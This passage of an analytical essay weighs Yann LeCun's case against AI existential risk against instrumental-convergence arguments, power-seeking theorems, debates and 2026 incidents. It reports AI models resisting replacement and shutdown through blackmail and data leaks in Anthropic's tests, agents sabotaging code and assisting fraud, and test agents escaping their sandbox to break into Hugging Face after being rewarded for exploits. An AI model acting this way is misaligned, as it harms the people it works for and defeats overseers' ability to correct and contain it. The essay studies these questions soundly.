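The essay led to a public argument on Facebook about whether a machine could seek power purely as a means to another goal. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person nearby will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

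Suppose the coffee is worth a reward of 1 and the chance of interruption is 1 percent. If the robot ignores the button, its expected reward is 0.99. If it presses the button first, its expected reward is 1, so the best policy is to press. The robot has a reason to stay on because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off, even though nobody gave it hatred, a taste for power or a survival instinct. Byrnes warned about this instrumental convergence, in which very different final goals can give an agent the same reason to stay on.

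LeCun replied that the example would matter only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared the concern to worrying about cars without brakes. He is right that a small change is enough in this example. If the designers subtract 0.5 for pressing the button, pressing it yields only 0.5, and the robot leaves the person alone.

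But the robot still has the same reason to avoid interruption, and it will use any method that the penalty does not cover. Zador unintentionally suggested one when he argued that killing people would be a risky and unnatural strategy, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

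LeCun also pointed out that once the coffee arrives, the robot has no further reason to stay on. That is true of errands, but not of continuing jobs such as running a power grid. He also expected people to add new terms to a machine's objective whenever it misbehaved, and thought that anyone who built a machine without a way to do this would be incompetent. But a machine pursuing its present objective may have a reason to resist the change, since afterward it would pursue that objective less. Finally, he proposed building a second machine solely to disable the first, and expected the second to win because specialized machines beat general ones. Bengio noted when he summed up the debate that the second machine would need a good objective too.

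LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives" than built-in ones, and again cited the orangutan. This may be true of animals, whose instincts can overpower a calculation. In a machine that plans, however, an instrumental goal matters as much as whatever the machine would lose without it. If being switched off means no coffee, the robot has as much reason to stay on as to fetch the coffee.

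Russell's best real example came from Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in this, because people had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. Near the end of the exchange, he suggested that he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective and that people must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective nobody could change.

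### A hub with three exits

*Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun* later credited both sides with good points but complained that "confusion hangs thick in the air." The debate lacked any measure of how often power is useful, though Russell had given one case in which it was. Zador thought such solutions were like answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but not what anyone should expect.

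In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes, simple mathematical worlds in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. They examined the best policies for all the reward functions an agent might have, rather than for just one.

A small example shows the idea. An agent can go left to a single end state, A, and remain there forever. Or it can go right to a hub that leads to three other end states, B, C and D, choose one of them and remain there. It stays so long that only the reward of the end state matters. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state has an equal chance of being the best. A is best one time in four, and the rest of the time the best one lies beyond the hub:

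P(the best policy goes to the hub) = 3/4

With n end states beyond the hub, the probability is n/(n + 1), so 99 of them would raise it to 99 percent. The agent goes to the hub because the end state it values is probably beyond it, not because it values the hub itself.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an agent could get from there by acting perfectly, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in A can expect 1/2, while an agent at the hub can choose the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. In this sense the hub gives the agent more power, just as money gives a person more power by helping with many goals.

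The tendency does not depend on any particular distribution. The rewards 10, 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 10 lies beyond the hub. Turner and colleagues used this kind of counting to prove general theorems. They showed that when one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

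If A is the state of being switched off, most reward functions make it best to avoid A, as in the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost can reach only one final screen instead of the thousands of possibilities open to a player who stays alive. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they physically could. This answers the charge that Russell was projecting human nature onto machines, because the hub example contains nothing human. It does not establish whether people are likely to build a machine that fits the example.

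### Designed goals and trained machines

Designers choose objectives deliberately rather than at random, and one simple term can reverse the tendency, much as LeCun would expect. In the hub example, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding a bonus of 0.5 for ending in A makes A the best end state about 73 percent of the time.

But if A is the off state, most of these machines would now switch themselves off before doing any work. With a bonus of 0.25, about half would turn themselves off and the rest would avoid it. The designers want a machine that works until someone stops it and then does not resist, and no single bonus achieves that for every goal the machine might have. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspected that ruling out harmful power-seeking might still be hard.

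A trained network is also rarely optimal, and it keeps whatever habits earned reward in the situations it faced. A robot that never encountered an off switch during training had no opportunity to learn to protect one. Turner now regards the focus on optimal policies as misleading, and thinks his original paper was wrong to treat reward as a trained system's goal.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They showed that a similar tendency appears in many decision procedures whose target outcome can be changed through a parameter, such as the goal. An agent in the hub example, for instance, might pick two of the four end states at random and go to the better one. Across random rewards, it still passes through the hub three times in four. This makes the result harder to dismiss, but it concerns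 a range of possible goals, and developers train a system toward a narrow part of that range.

LeCun's own design fits the original theorems better than a language model does, because an objective-driven machine chooses actions by searching for the best plan. If its objective is wrong, it has the same kind of reason to avoid correction as Russell's robot.

### More options are not always more power

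The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow sees some truth in the hub example but disputes what people infer from it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He found that Sia would be biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires and toward choices that allow more choices later.

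The hub example shows the bias toward later choices, which Gallow showed can work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more later choices, so random desires tend to favor it. Keeping options open may therefore be reckless in some situations, and we cannot tell from a general argument about options which situation a real machine will face.

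Gallow also argued that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he does not try to become one because the time it would take is worth more to him. Similarly, if Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the milk. In a discussion of his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, he said that plans for gaining power also tend to leave more to chance. One bias therefore favors such plans and another counts against them, and he did not know which was stronger.

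Even the bias toward keeping one's desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible of Bostrom's predictions, is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to its goals, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. If so, rationality alone would not make a machine resist changes to its goals.

Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. That seems right, but the case for worry doesn't depend on catastrophe being the default, since a tendency that is weak on average could still matter a great deal when a machine stands to gain most.

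Tarsney's analysis suggests which situations those are. He found that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. If one position leads to B and C and another to D and E, neither gives more power in general. But power predicts behavior much better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute control. A position from which the agent can reach every end state is at least as good as any other for every possible goal, random or designed, if the agent gives up nothing to get there. The argument is therefore weak for a modest assistant but stronger for a machine that could plausibly defeat all opposition.

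Wanting power does not imply wanting everyone dead. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that states seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI that cared even a little about people might also spare them, though humanity could still lose control of its future.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Gallow thought progress would require studying the desires AI systems actually have. The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative to protect its position or reach its goal. The researchers had language models act as an assistant at a fictional company. In the blackmail scenario, the model learned from emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair.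 The researchers did not tell it to blackmail anyone, but they left it no acceptable way to prevent the replacement.

The researchers tested 16 models. According to the software developer Simon Willison, models from every developer misbehaved in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Some blackmailed officials, and some leaked sensitive information to competitors. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time. On the surface, these models behaved like Russell's robot, using the means available when a person stood in the way of what they had to protect.

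Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warned against reading so much into such results. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming AI to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Ape researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. The field collapsed after he discovered that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

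Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in many studies of AI: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and a readiness to attribute beliefs and desires to a model. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers had blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result shows that a model can produce blackmail, but gives little indication of how often it would do so in a less contrived setting. Summerfield and colleagues compared such a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster does not show what the actor wants offstage.

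Summerfield and colleagues also pointed out that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. Other experiments have found that models sometimes evade human oversight, but in some of those experiments the model had received conflicting instructions. They suggested testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, such as by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then giving it information that another is better. If the model's responses are just as inconsistent, its behavior may have little to do with a wish to survive.

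Anthropic also wanted to persuade people. A member of its alignment science team said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people," including policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). This explains why the researchers built such a dramatic scenario. It doesn't make the results false, but it is a reason not to treat 96 percent as an estimate of how often models would blackmail people in real offices.

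The criticism is less effective against the study as a counterexample to LeCun. He claims that machines will lack ambition unless somebody gives it to them, but in the study a story about being replaced was enough to produce behavior that looks ambitious. Calling this role-play does not help much, as The Next Web (2026) observed, because a model with access to a real email account that plays a blackmailer sends the threat to a real person.

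### What changed in 2026

By 2026 the original scenario no longer led Anthropic's models to blackmail. The Next Web reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its training. One method was to write stories in which AI characters face similar pressure, refuse to do harm and explain their reasons.

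This is good evidence for LeCun's view that people can train bad behavior out of a machine once they see it. But training on prompts very close to the test can lower the blackmail rate without making a model behave well in unfamiliar situations, as Anthropic cautioned. The test is also now famous. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario with models from several companies. Every model clearly refused in the espionage scenario, and in the blackmail scenario the models either refused or ran out of space while reasoning toward a refusal. The study concluded that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios.

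The most direct follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), looked for new failures. It described frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) acting as autonomous agents and sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling and coaching whistleblowers. These case studies show that such failures happen but not how common they are, so Summerfield's warning about anecdotes applies here too.

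The new cases support Carlsmith's premise about unintended goals and behavior more clearly than his premise about power. A model that helps a dishonest user commit fraud is behaving badly, but it is not necessarily trying to gain control of anything. The cases also suggest that eliminating blackmail in one set of scenarios did not solve the wider problem of getting autonomous models to act as their developers intend.

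### Learning from people who evolved

The 2019 essay argues that AI did not evolve and therefore did not acquire the instincts of violent primates. But language models learn from text written by humans, who descend from those primates. Summerfield and colleagues have doubts about the experiments but consider this a good reason to study the danger. People constantly scheme to deceive others and gain resources or power, and the training data describes those schemes. A model may copy and generalize them as it does other kinds of planning. Later safety training may suppress the behavior only partially or superficially.

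LeCun accepts part of this, since one of his reasons for calling language models intrinsically unsafe is that they imitate human writers. That is hard to reconcile with the simple version of his claim about dominance. Evolution can indirectly influence the behavior of a machine that imitates people, so the machine could have a drive for power that nobody put there on purpose.

Still, imitation does not favor domination in particular. Human text also contains honest officials, loyal assistants and people who give up power when their term ends, and most people in most stories are not trying to rule the world. Anthropic relies on this when it uses stories about well-behaved AI characters. A model that learns from human text may pick up many patterns of behavior, and which one appears can depend on the situation and on later training. This is less worrying than a machine with a fixed ambition,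 but it undermines the assurance that a machine will have only the drives its designers chose.

LeCun's reassurance about present models therefore rests mainly on what they cannot do. The Decoder reported that he considers agentic misalignment scenarios exaggerated because language models cannot truly plan, and that he sees danger only if systems become autonomous. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he warned that giving such models the power to act "might be dangerous" because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions. An agent with no drive to dominate can still do harm through incompetence, or through obedience, as LeCun thinks OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But an argument from incompetence becomes less reassuring as agents improve, whereas the 2019 argument was supposed to hold even for machines much smarter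 than people.

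## The Munk Debate and the claim that safety will be engineered step by step

LeCun also gives a reason for confidence that holds even if machines become very capable. He expects engineers to increase AI's abilities gradually, fix each problem as it appears, and refuse to deploy anything they cannot make safe. If he is right, Carlsmith's correction premise is false, because people would repair dangerous systems while they still could.

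He defended this view in Toronto on June 22, 2023, at one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which two teams argue over a motion and the audience votes before and after. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio argued for it alongside Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the call for a six-month pause. LeCun argued against it alongside Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. A week earlier, LeCun had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous," according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023).

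### What the four speakers argued

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed each speaker before the debate. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) later compared the speakers' positions on stage. He openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, but his comparison shows that the two skeptics disagreed considerably with each other.

| Speaker | Side | Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Main argument |
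|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | For | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | People could misuse it or lose control of it |
| Max Tegmark | For | Yes | Humans could lose control in several ways, including by being outcompeted |
| Yann LeCun | Against | Yes, though important elements are missing | People will build it to be safe |
| Melanie Mitchell | Against | No | AI is a tool with no wishes of its own, and society is resilient |

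Tegmark told Griffiths that a machine might harm people while pursuing some other goal, or that a malicious person might order a perfectly obedient machine to kill people. Even if machines obeyed and nobody meant harm, he said, companies that kept a human chief executive would lose to companies that used an AI one. Armies and governments that kept humans in charge would lose in the same way, until humans were neither in control nor needed.

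Mitchell thought the evidence for such fears was poor. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why. She investigated and found that a person had guided the model throughout, suggested using a hired worker, and typed everything in. She considered misuse the only plausible route to catastrophe, and expected society's many layers of institutions to withstand it. Her account of AI as a passive tool fits the GPT-4 of 2023 better than it fits the agents of 2026.

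LeCun, by contrast, accepted that machines will surpass people. He told Griffiths that he had a possible design for making them safe, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." On stage, Bengio replied that anyone proposing solutions to the safety problem must believe there is a problem to fix, according to *Munk debate on AI*. This was a good reply to the claim that the threat is ridiculous, but a weaker one to LeCun's considered view that the problem exists and engineers will solve it.

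The wording of the motion made it hard for the two sides to engage with each other. Tegmark said his team was only arguing that the risk was not zero, while LeCun called it negligible, and both statements could be true. But their estimates were far apart. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the risk above 10 percent, and LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Von Wendt first credited Bengio with an estimate of 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected him in a comment, saying that the figure was the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop.

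### The vote

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Afterward the split was 64 to 36. The team that gains votes wins, so Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a victory for LeCun and Mitchell, although most voters still thought AI posed an existential threat.

The result is weak evidence about who argued better. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email, and the people who answered may not have been typical of the audience. If the two votes had been independent random samples, each would have needed about 1,900 voters for a three-point change to stand out clearly from chance. Three points is also the net change, and many more people could have switched in both directions, although Munk Debates (2023) described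 the result as only 3 percent of the audience changing their opinions. Von Wendt also watched a show of hands among the people seated behind the stage, and it looked almost like a tie.

Von Wendt suspected that Mitchell had helped LeCun by being more dismissive than he was. LeCun admitted that superhuman AI was possible and could be dangerous, so he sounded moderate next to her. Von Wendt called this speculative, but the difference between their arguments has remained relevant. Mitchell's argument depended on superhuman AI being far away, while LeCun's was meant to hold even if it was close.

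### Why LeCun compares AI to jet engines

LeCun told Griffiths that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem," like making turbojets safe. He argued that nobody has yet invented the architecture for human-level AI, so demanding to know how to control it is like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. He expected the work to be arduous, but said that people now fly with complete peace of mind because engineers put enormous resources into making jet engines reliable.

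LeCun thinks several features of AI development will make the same process possible. People will have to build human-level AI deliberately, because it will not emerge by accident. He expects them to start with systems much less intelligent than humans, run them in a sandbox where they can be switched off, and gradually make them smarter. Companies will have no reason to sell dangerous machines, because customers will not want them. If nobody can make such a machine safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it."

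As a precedent, LeCun pointed to the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people seriously considered in the 1950s. The US government funded a nuclear rocket program, Project Orion, and then abandoned it. The example shows that people can give up a promising technology because it is dangerous. But the 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space helped end Orion, whereas LeCun argues that AI developers will stop of their own accord.

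Some people who worry about existential risk share his respect for ordinary engineering. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's head of mission alignment, counted himself among them in 2021 when he wrote that adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough. He thought rejecting those practices wholesale was one of the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes him and adds that almost nobody in the field treats writing a detailed specification as the most important task. An engineer can test a turbojet against a written list of what it must withstand, but nobody has a comparable list for a machine that is supposed to act well in any situation.

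The history of jets also shows what step-by-step improvement requires. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other, and the operators grounded the fleet. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until it split, which showed that repeated flights had fatigued the metal. Later airliners were much safer. Engineers could learn from these failures because the crashes were obvious and killed only the people on board, and because the other Comets could not resist being grounded. Engineers would not have the same opportunity with a machine that hides its faults, or whose first serious failure is too large to recover from.

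### Whether the change could be sudden

The oldest version of this dispute is about speed. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer now among the most pessimistic people in the field, debated the future of AI on a blog before thousands of readers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades and each invention helping with the next. Yudkowsky thought a machine that could improve itself might go from unimpressive to unstoppable very quickly, which people in the field call a hard takeoff.

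LeCun had a bad-tempered argument with Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023, two months before the Munk Debate. He accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering and called the hard takeoff scenario "utterly impossible." He also used an early version of his analogy with law, using corporations as the example.

Yudkowsky replied that a corporation is a poor model of a superintelligence because people's abilities do not add up well. He doubted that all of Meta's employees combined were more brilliant in every respect than the mathematician John von Neumann. He also cited a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a huge team of players from around the world, even though grandmasters were advising them. Chess favors his argument because it allows only one move at a time, while a company can do thousands of things at once. But finding a clever strategy is more like playing chess than assembling cars, and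 the ability to find such strategies is what would make a superintelligence hard to control.

Around the same time, LeCun wrote that the worst that could happen was that people would fail to find a way to make these machines safe and so would not deploy them. That is the worst case only if developers recognize every unsafe machine as unsafe and none of them deploys one. His argument needs both assumptions even if takeoff is gradual.

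Gradual progress may also be fast. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has argued against Yudkowsky's view for years, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be faster than any economic growth in history, and would leave governments and engineers a few years rather than decades. A person can therefore reject the idea that a machine will become all-powerful overnight and still doubt that there will be enough time to make AI safe.

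LeCun himself thinks safety takes a long time. When OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it aimed to solve the central technical problems of alignment within four years, he objected that nobody simply "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, because reliability comes from continuous refinement. He was probably right, but this makes the speed of progress more important, because capability will get ahead of reliability if it improves faster.

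In October 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were voicing fears about control, and the industry was debating whether to slow down. In Seoul that month, LeCun opposed slowing down and again ruled out a sudden leap. He told 박 and other reporters that developing AI is safer than building jets. That claim is bolder than his 2023 comparison, and it depends on having proper safety standards. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of jet until a regulator has certified it, but most of the world has no equivalent certificate for a new AI model.

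### Bengio's reply

Bengio has debated LeCun many times, and in July 2024 he published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a long answer to the arguments he kept hearing. One section responds to people who think that companies will only design well-behaved AI. Bengio agrees that companies would like their products to be safe, but points out that safety and profit can conflict. Fossil fuel companies kept selling their products as the climate warmed, and drug companies sold thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. He adds that when a risk is very uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution in time.

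Thalidomide supports LeCun in one respect, because it shows that people can learn from a disaster if it leaves them able to learn. Doctors noticed the harm, companies withdrew the drug, and governments wrote stricter rules for testing medicines. But thousands of children had been injured by then, and the rules came from legislators.

Bengio doubts that people would get many such chances with a superintelligent machine, writing that it is "not clear that we will be able to iterate many times." The machine would find loopholes in its instructions faster than the best legal team finds them in laws, especially when its goal was hard to reach otherwise. Engineers also cannot inspect an AI system as they would a turbine blade, because they design only how it learns, and what it learns may be too complex for them to detect hidden intentions.

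AI also differs from jets in that it can help build its successor. Bengio argues that a machine needs only the abilities of a top AI researcher to start this process. A company that has trained one such system could run hundreds of thousands of copies without rest. He thinks this could take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within months. That is slower than the overnight takeoff LeCun rejects, but much faster than the development of jet engines, and faster than legislation and treaties, which usually take years.

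LeCun told Griffiths that if bad actors get powerful AI, the good people will have more powerful AI, since they are more numerous and better funded. He pointed out that social media companies already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. Bengio answers that numbers matter less when attacking is easier than defending. An attacker could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders struggled to find a cure. Human attackers have some reason to hold back because the disease might infect them too, but a machine would not have that reason.

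Bengio's argument is stronger on competition than on takeoff. Nobody knew in 2024 whether automated researchers would speed up progress by a factor of two or a hundred, and his "matter of months" was only a possibility. But he doesn't need to prove danger, because he thinks the stakes are high enough that people should have very strong evidence of safety before they stop worrying. LeCun told Griffiths, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried," but he had not built it, and few aviation engineers would accept an unbuilt design as evidence that an engine is safe.

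### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. LeCun had told Griffiths three years earlier that developers would keep immature systems in a sandbox and could switch them off, so the incident tested that claim fairly directly.

LeCun did not think the recent incidents counted against him. In an interview with Forlini that Fortune published on October 1, he said he had "zero concerns" about them because he blamed the leaky sandboxes, not the agents. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also blamed some of the laboratories' poor decisions on "paranoia" among followers of effective altruism, a movement he associates with fear of AI, and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded." Those remarks are about people's motives and have no bearing on whether better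 sandboxes would be enough.

Jordan's diagnosis was similar to Cerf's. He called the incident "bad engineering practices" and said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. In his account, OpenAI ran rather stupid experiments, let the agents do anything and encouraged them. He dismissed the later calls for regulation as theater but predicted that "there will be other episodes."

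Better engineering could probably have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI, one of the richest and most experienced AI developers in the world, did not do it. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that staff had noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission about two months earlier. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so one careless team cannot explain all of these incidents.

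The incident also exposed a gap in the promise not to deploy unsafe machines. An internal research model that OpenAI had not released was mainly responsible. The promise rests on the assumption that a system can do little harm to outsiders before its release, but this one harmed another company while OpenAI was still finding out what it could do.

LeCun's remark that the agents did as they were asked is only partly reassuring. They were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, and nothing suggests that escaping was itself a goal. But OpenAI found that its training may have accidentally reinforced the behavior, because models were sometimes rewarded after exploiting a security flaw instead of doing the task as intended. This is close to Bengio's point that engineers choose how a system learns and then discover what it has learned.

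The aftermath fits LeCun's account better. People noticed the failure and survived it. OpenAI published a technical report, much as an accident investigator would, and acknowledged that earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. Although it was racing other companies, it also paused some work and delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. The harder cases for LeCun are failures that nobody notices and failures by machines capable enough to stop people from fixing them.

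### What METR found at Anthropic

Judging how near those machines are partly means asking what keeps present models safe. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and they were not sure that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

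Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so other evidence could change their conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Their conclusion agrees with LeCun's statement in Seoul that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. It gives much less support to his comparison with jets, which are powerful but safe because engineers understand how they fail. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, developers will need another way to keep it safe when it is stronger.

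The following month, METR studied the speed of progress with much better access to Anthropic's data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, which is the process Bengio had described. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

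These estimates are uncertain because much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Air accident investigators, by contrast, publish their findings so that rival manufacturers can avoid the same fault. The redacted material was about the pace of research, not accidents, but the redaction shows how competition can keep outsiders from checking the facts that LeCun's argument depends on.

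LeCun could fairly call a doubling of the pace gradual rather than a sudden takeoff, but it would still leave less time for a method that relies on repeated repair. Suppose that, at the old pace, a machine too capable to correct was four years away, and that finding and fixing a serious flaw takes six months. Engineers would have time for eight rounds of repair at the old pace but only four at twice the pace, unless AI speeds up the repairs as well. It may do so for flaws that are easy to test, such as a leaky sandbox. But METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and it is hard to specify what counts as safe behavior in a situation nobody has tried.

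## The object on the table and the claim that language models lack world models

Engineers will have more time for repairs if today's approach to AI can never produce a machine too capable to correct. LeCun thinks it can't, because language models learn from text, and he does not believe that text can give a system an adequate world model. His best-known example comes from a January 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, ten months before ChatGPT appeared. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too, but LeCun believed that no text explains this. He said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never going to learn about this," however powerful it became.

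GPT-4, which OpenAI released fourteen months later, answered the question correctly. It probably did not copy the answer from the podcast, since nearly all of its training text dated from before September 2021. GPT-4 was not purely a text model, because OpenAI had built it to handle images too, but text-only models released since then, such as DeepSeek's R1, also answer questions like this easily.

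Text can teach facts that no sentence states, so a language model could learn this one even if LeCun was right that nobody had written it down. A novel might describe cups rattling as a waiter wheels in a trolley, or a lamp on a captain's desk moving with the ship as it rolls. A network that has to predict the next word in thousands of such passages will do better if it represents objects as moving with whatever they rest on. The answer is also less obvious than LeCun suggested. If someone jerks the table hard enough, the object slides or stays behind, so a good answer would include friction.

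### One example and the wider thesis

A thesis can still be true when an example meant to illustrate it fails. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized language models, had a similar dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander in 2022. In *My Bet*, Alexander gave a newer model questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2. He also tried a similar question for each one to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found that it had not. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that developers had fixed some of his examples but argued that the general problems, including physical reasoning, remained.

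Marcus's reply is reasonable up to a point, since a model can answer one question about tables correctly and still fail when the furniture changes. But if defenders of a thesis keep it after every example they chose has failed to support it, they should say what result would change their minds.

LeCun kept the thesis and made it more general. In May 2024, over a year after GPT-4, he told the Financial Times that language models "do not understand the physical world" and cannot reason in any reasonable sense of the word, according to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on November 30, 2026 that he still thinks training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence (*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*). That claim is much harder to disprove than the one about the table, because a system can fall short of humans in some respects while surpassing them in others.

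He told Fridman that intelligence itself may be statistics of a particular kind, and his case does not rest on the familiar complaint that language models are "just statistics." He cares whether the statistics capture causes, and he thinks a machine learns causes when its own actions are among the inputs to its predictions. He gave the example of a teenager driving beside a cliff, who knows in advance that turning the wheel the wrong way will send the car over the edge. A system that learns only by trial and error, without a model of the world, has to go over the edge thousands of times before it learns not to turn that way.

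### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's main argument against relying on text is that there is too little information in it. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In his more recent talks, LeCun assumes that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, or one byte for each of their 2 million fibers. The total is

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

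He compares this with a language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At about 3 bytes each, the tokens come to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly less data than a four-year-old has seen. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much text.

The size of the child's lead depends heavily on the assumptions. At Harvard in March 2024, LeCun assumed that each fiber carries 10 bytes per second instead of one, and compared the child with a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each. On those figures, the child takes in about 50 times as much data as the model and overtakes it after only 300 waking hours. With the newer figures, the child's lead is 28 percent, and a company could eliminate it by finding more text.

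Bytes are also a poor measure of what a learner can use. Two successive glimpses of a kitchen are almost identical, whereas a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation into a few hundred pages. LeCun has answered that redundancy helps, because a network can learn to predict one part of its input from another only if the parts are related. This is a good reason to train on video, but it doesn't show that the extra bytes contain facts about the world that text lacks.

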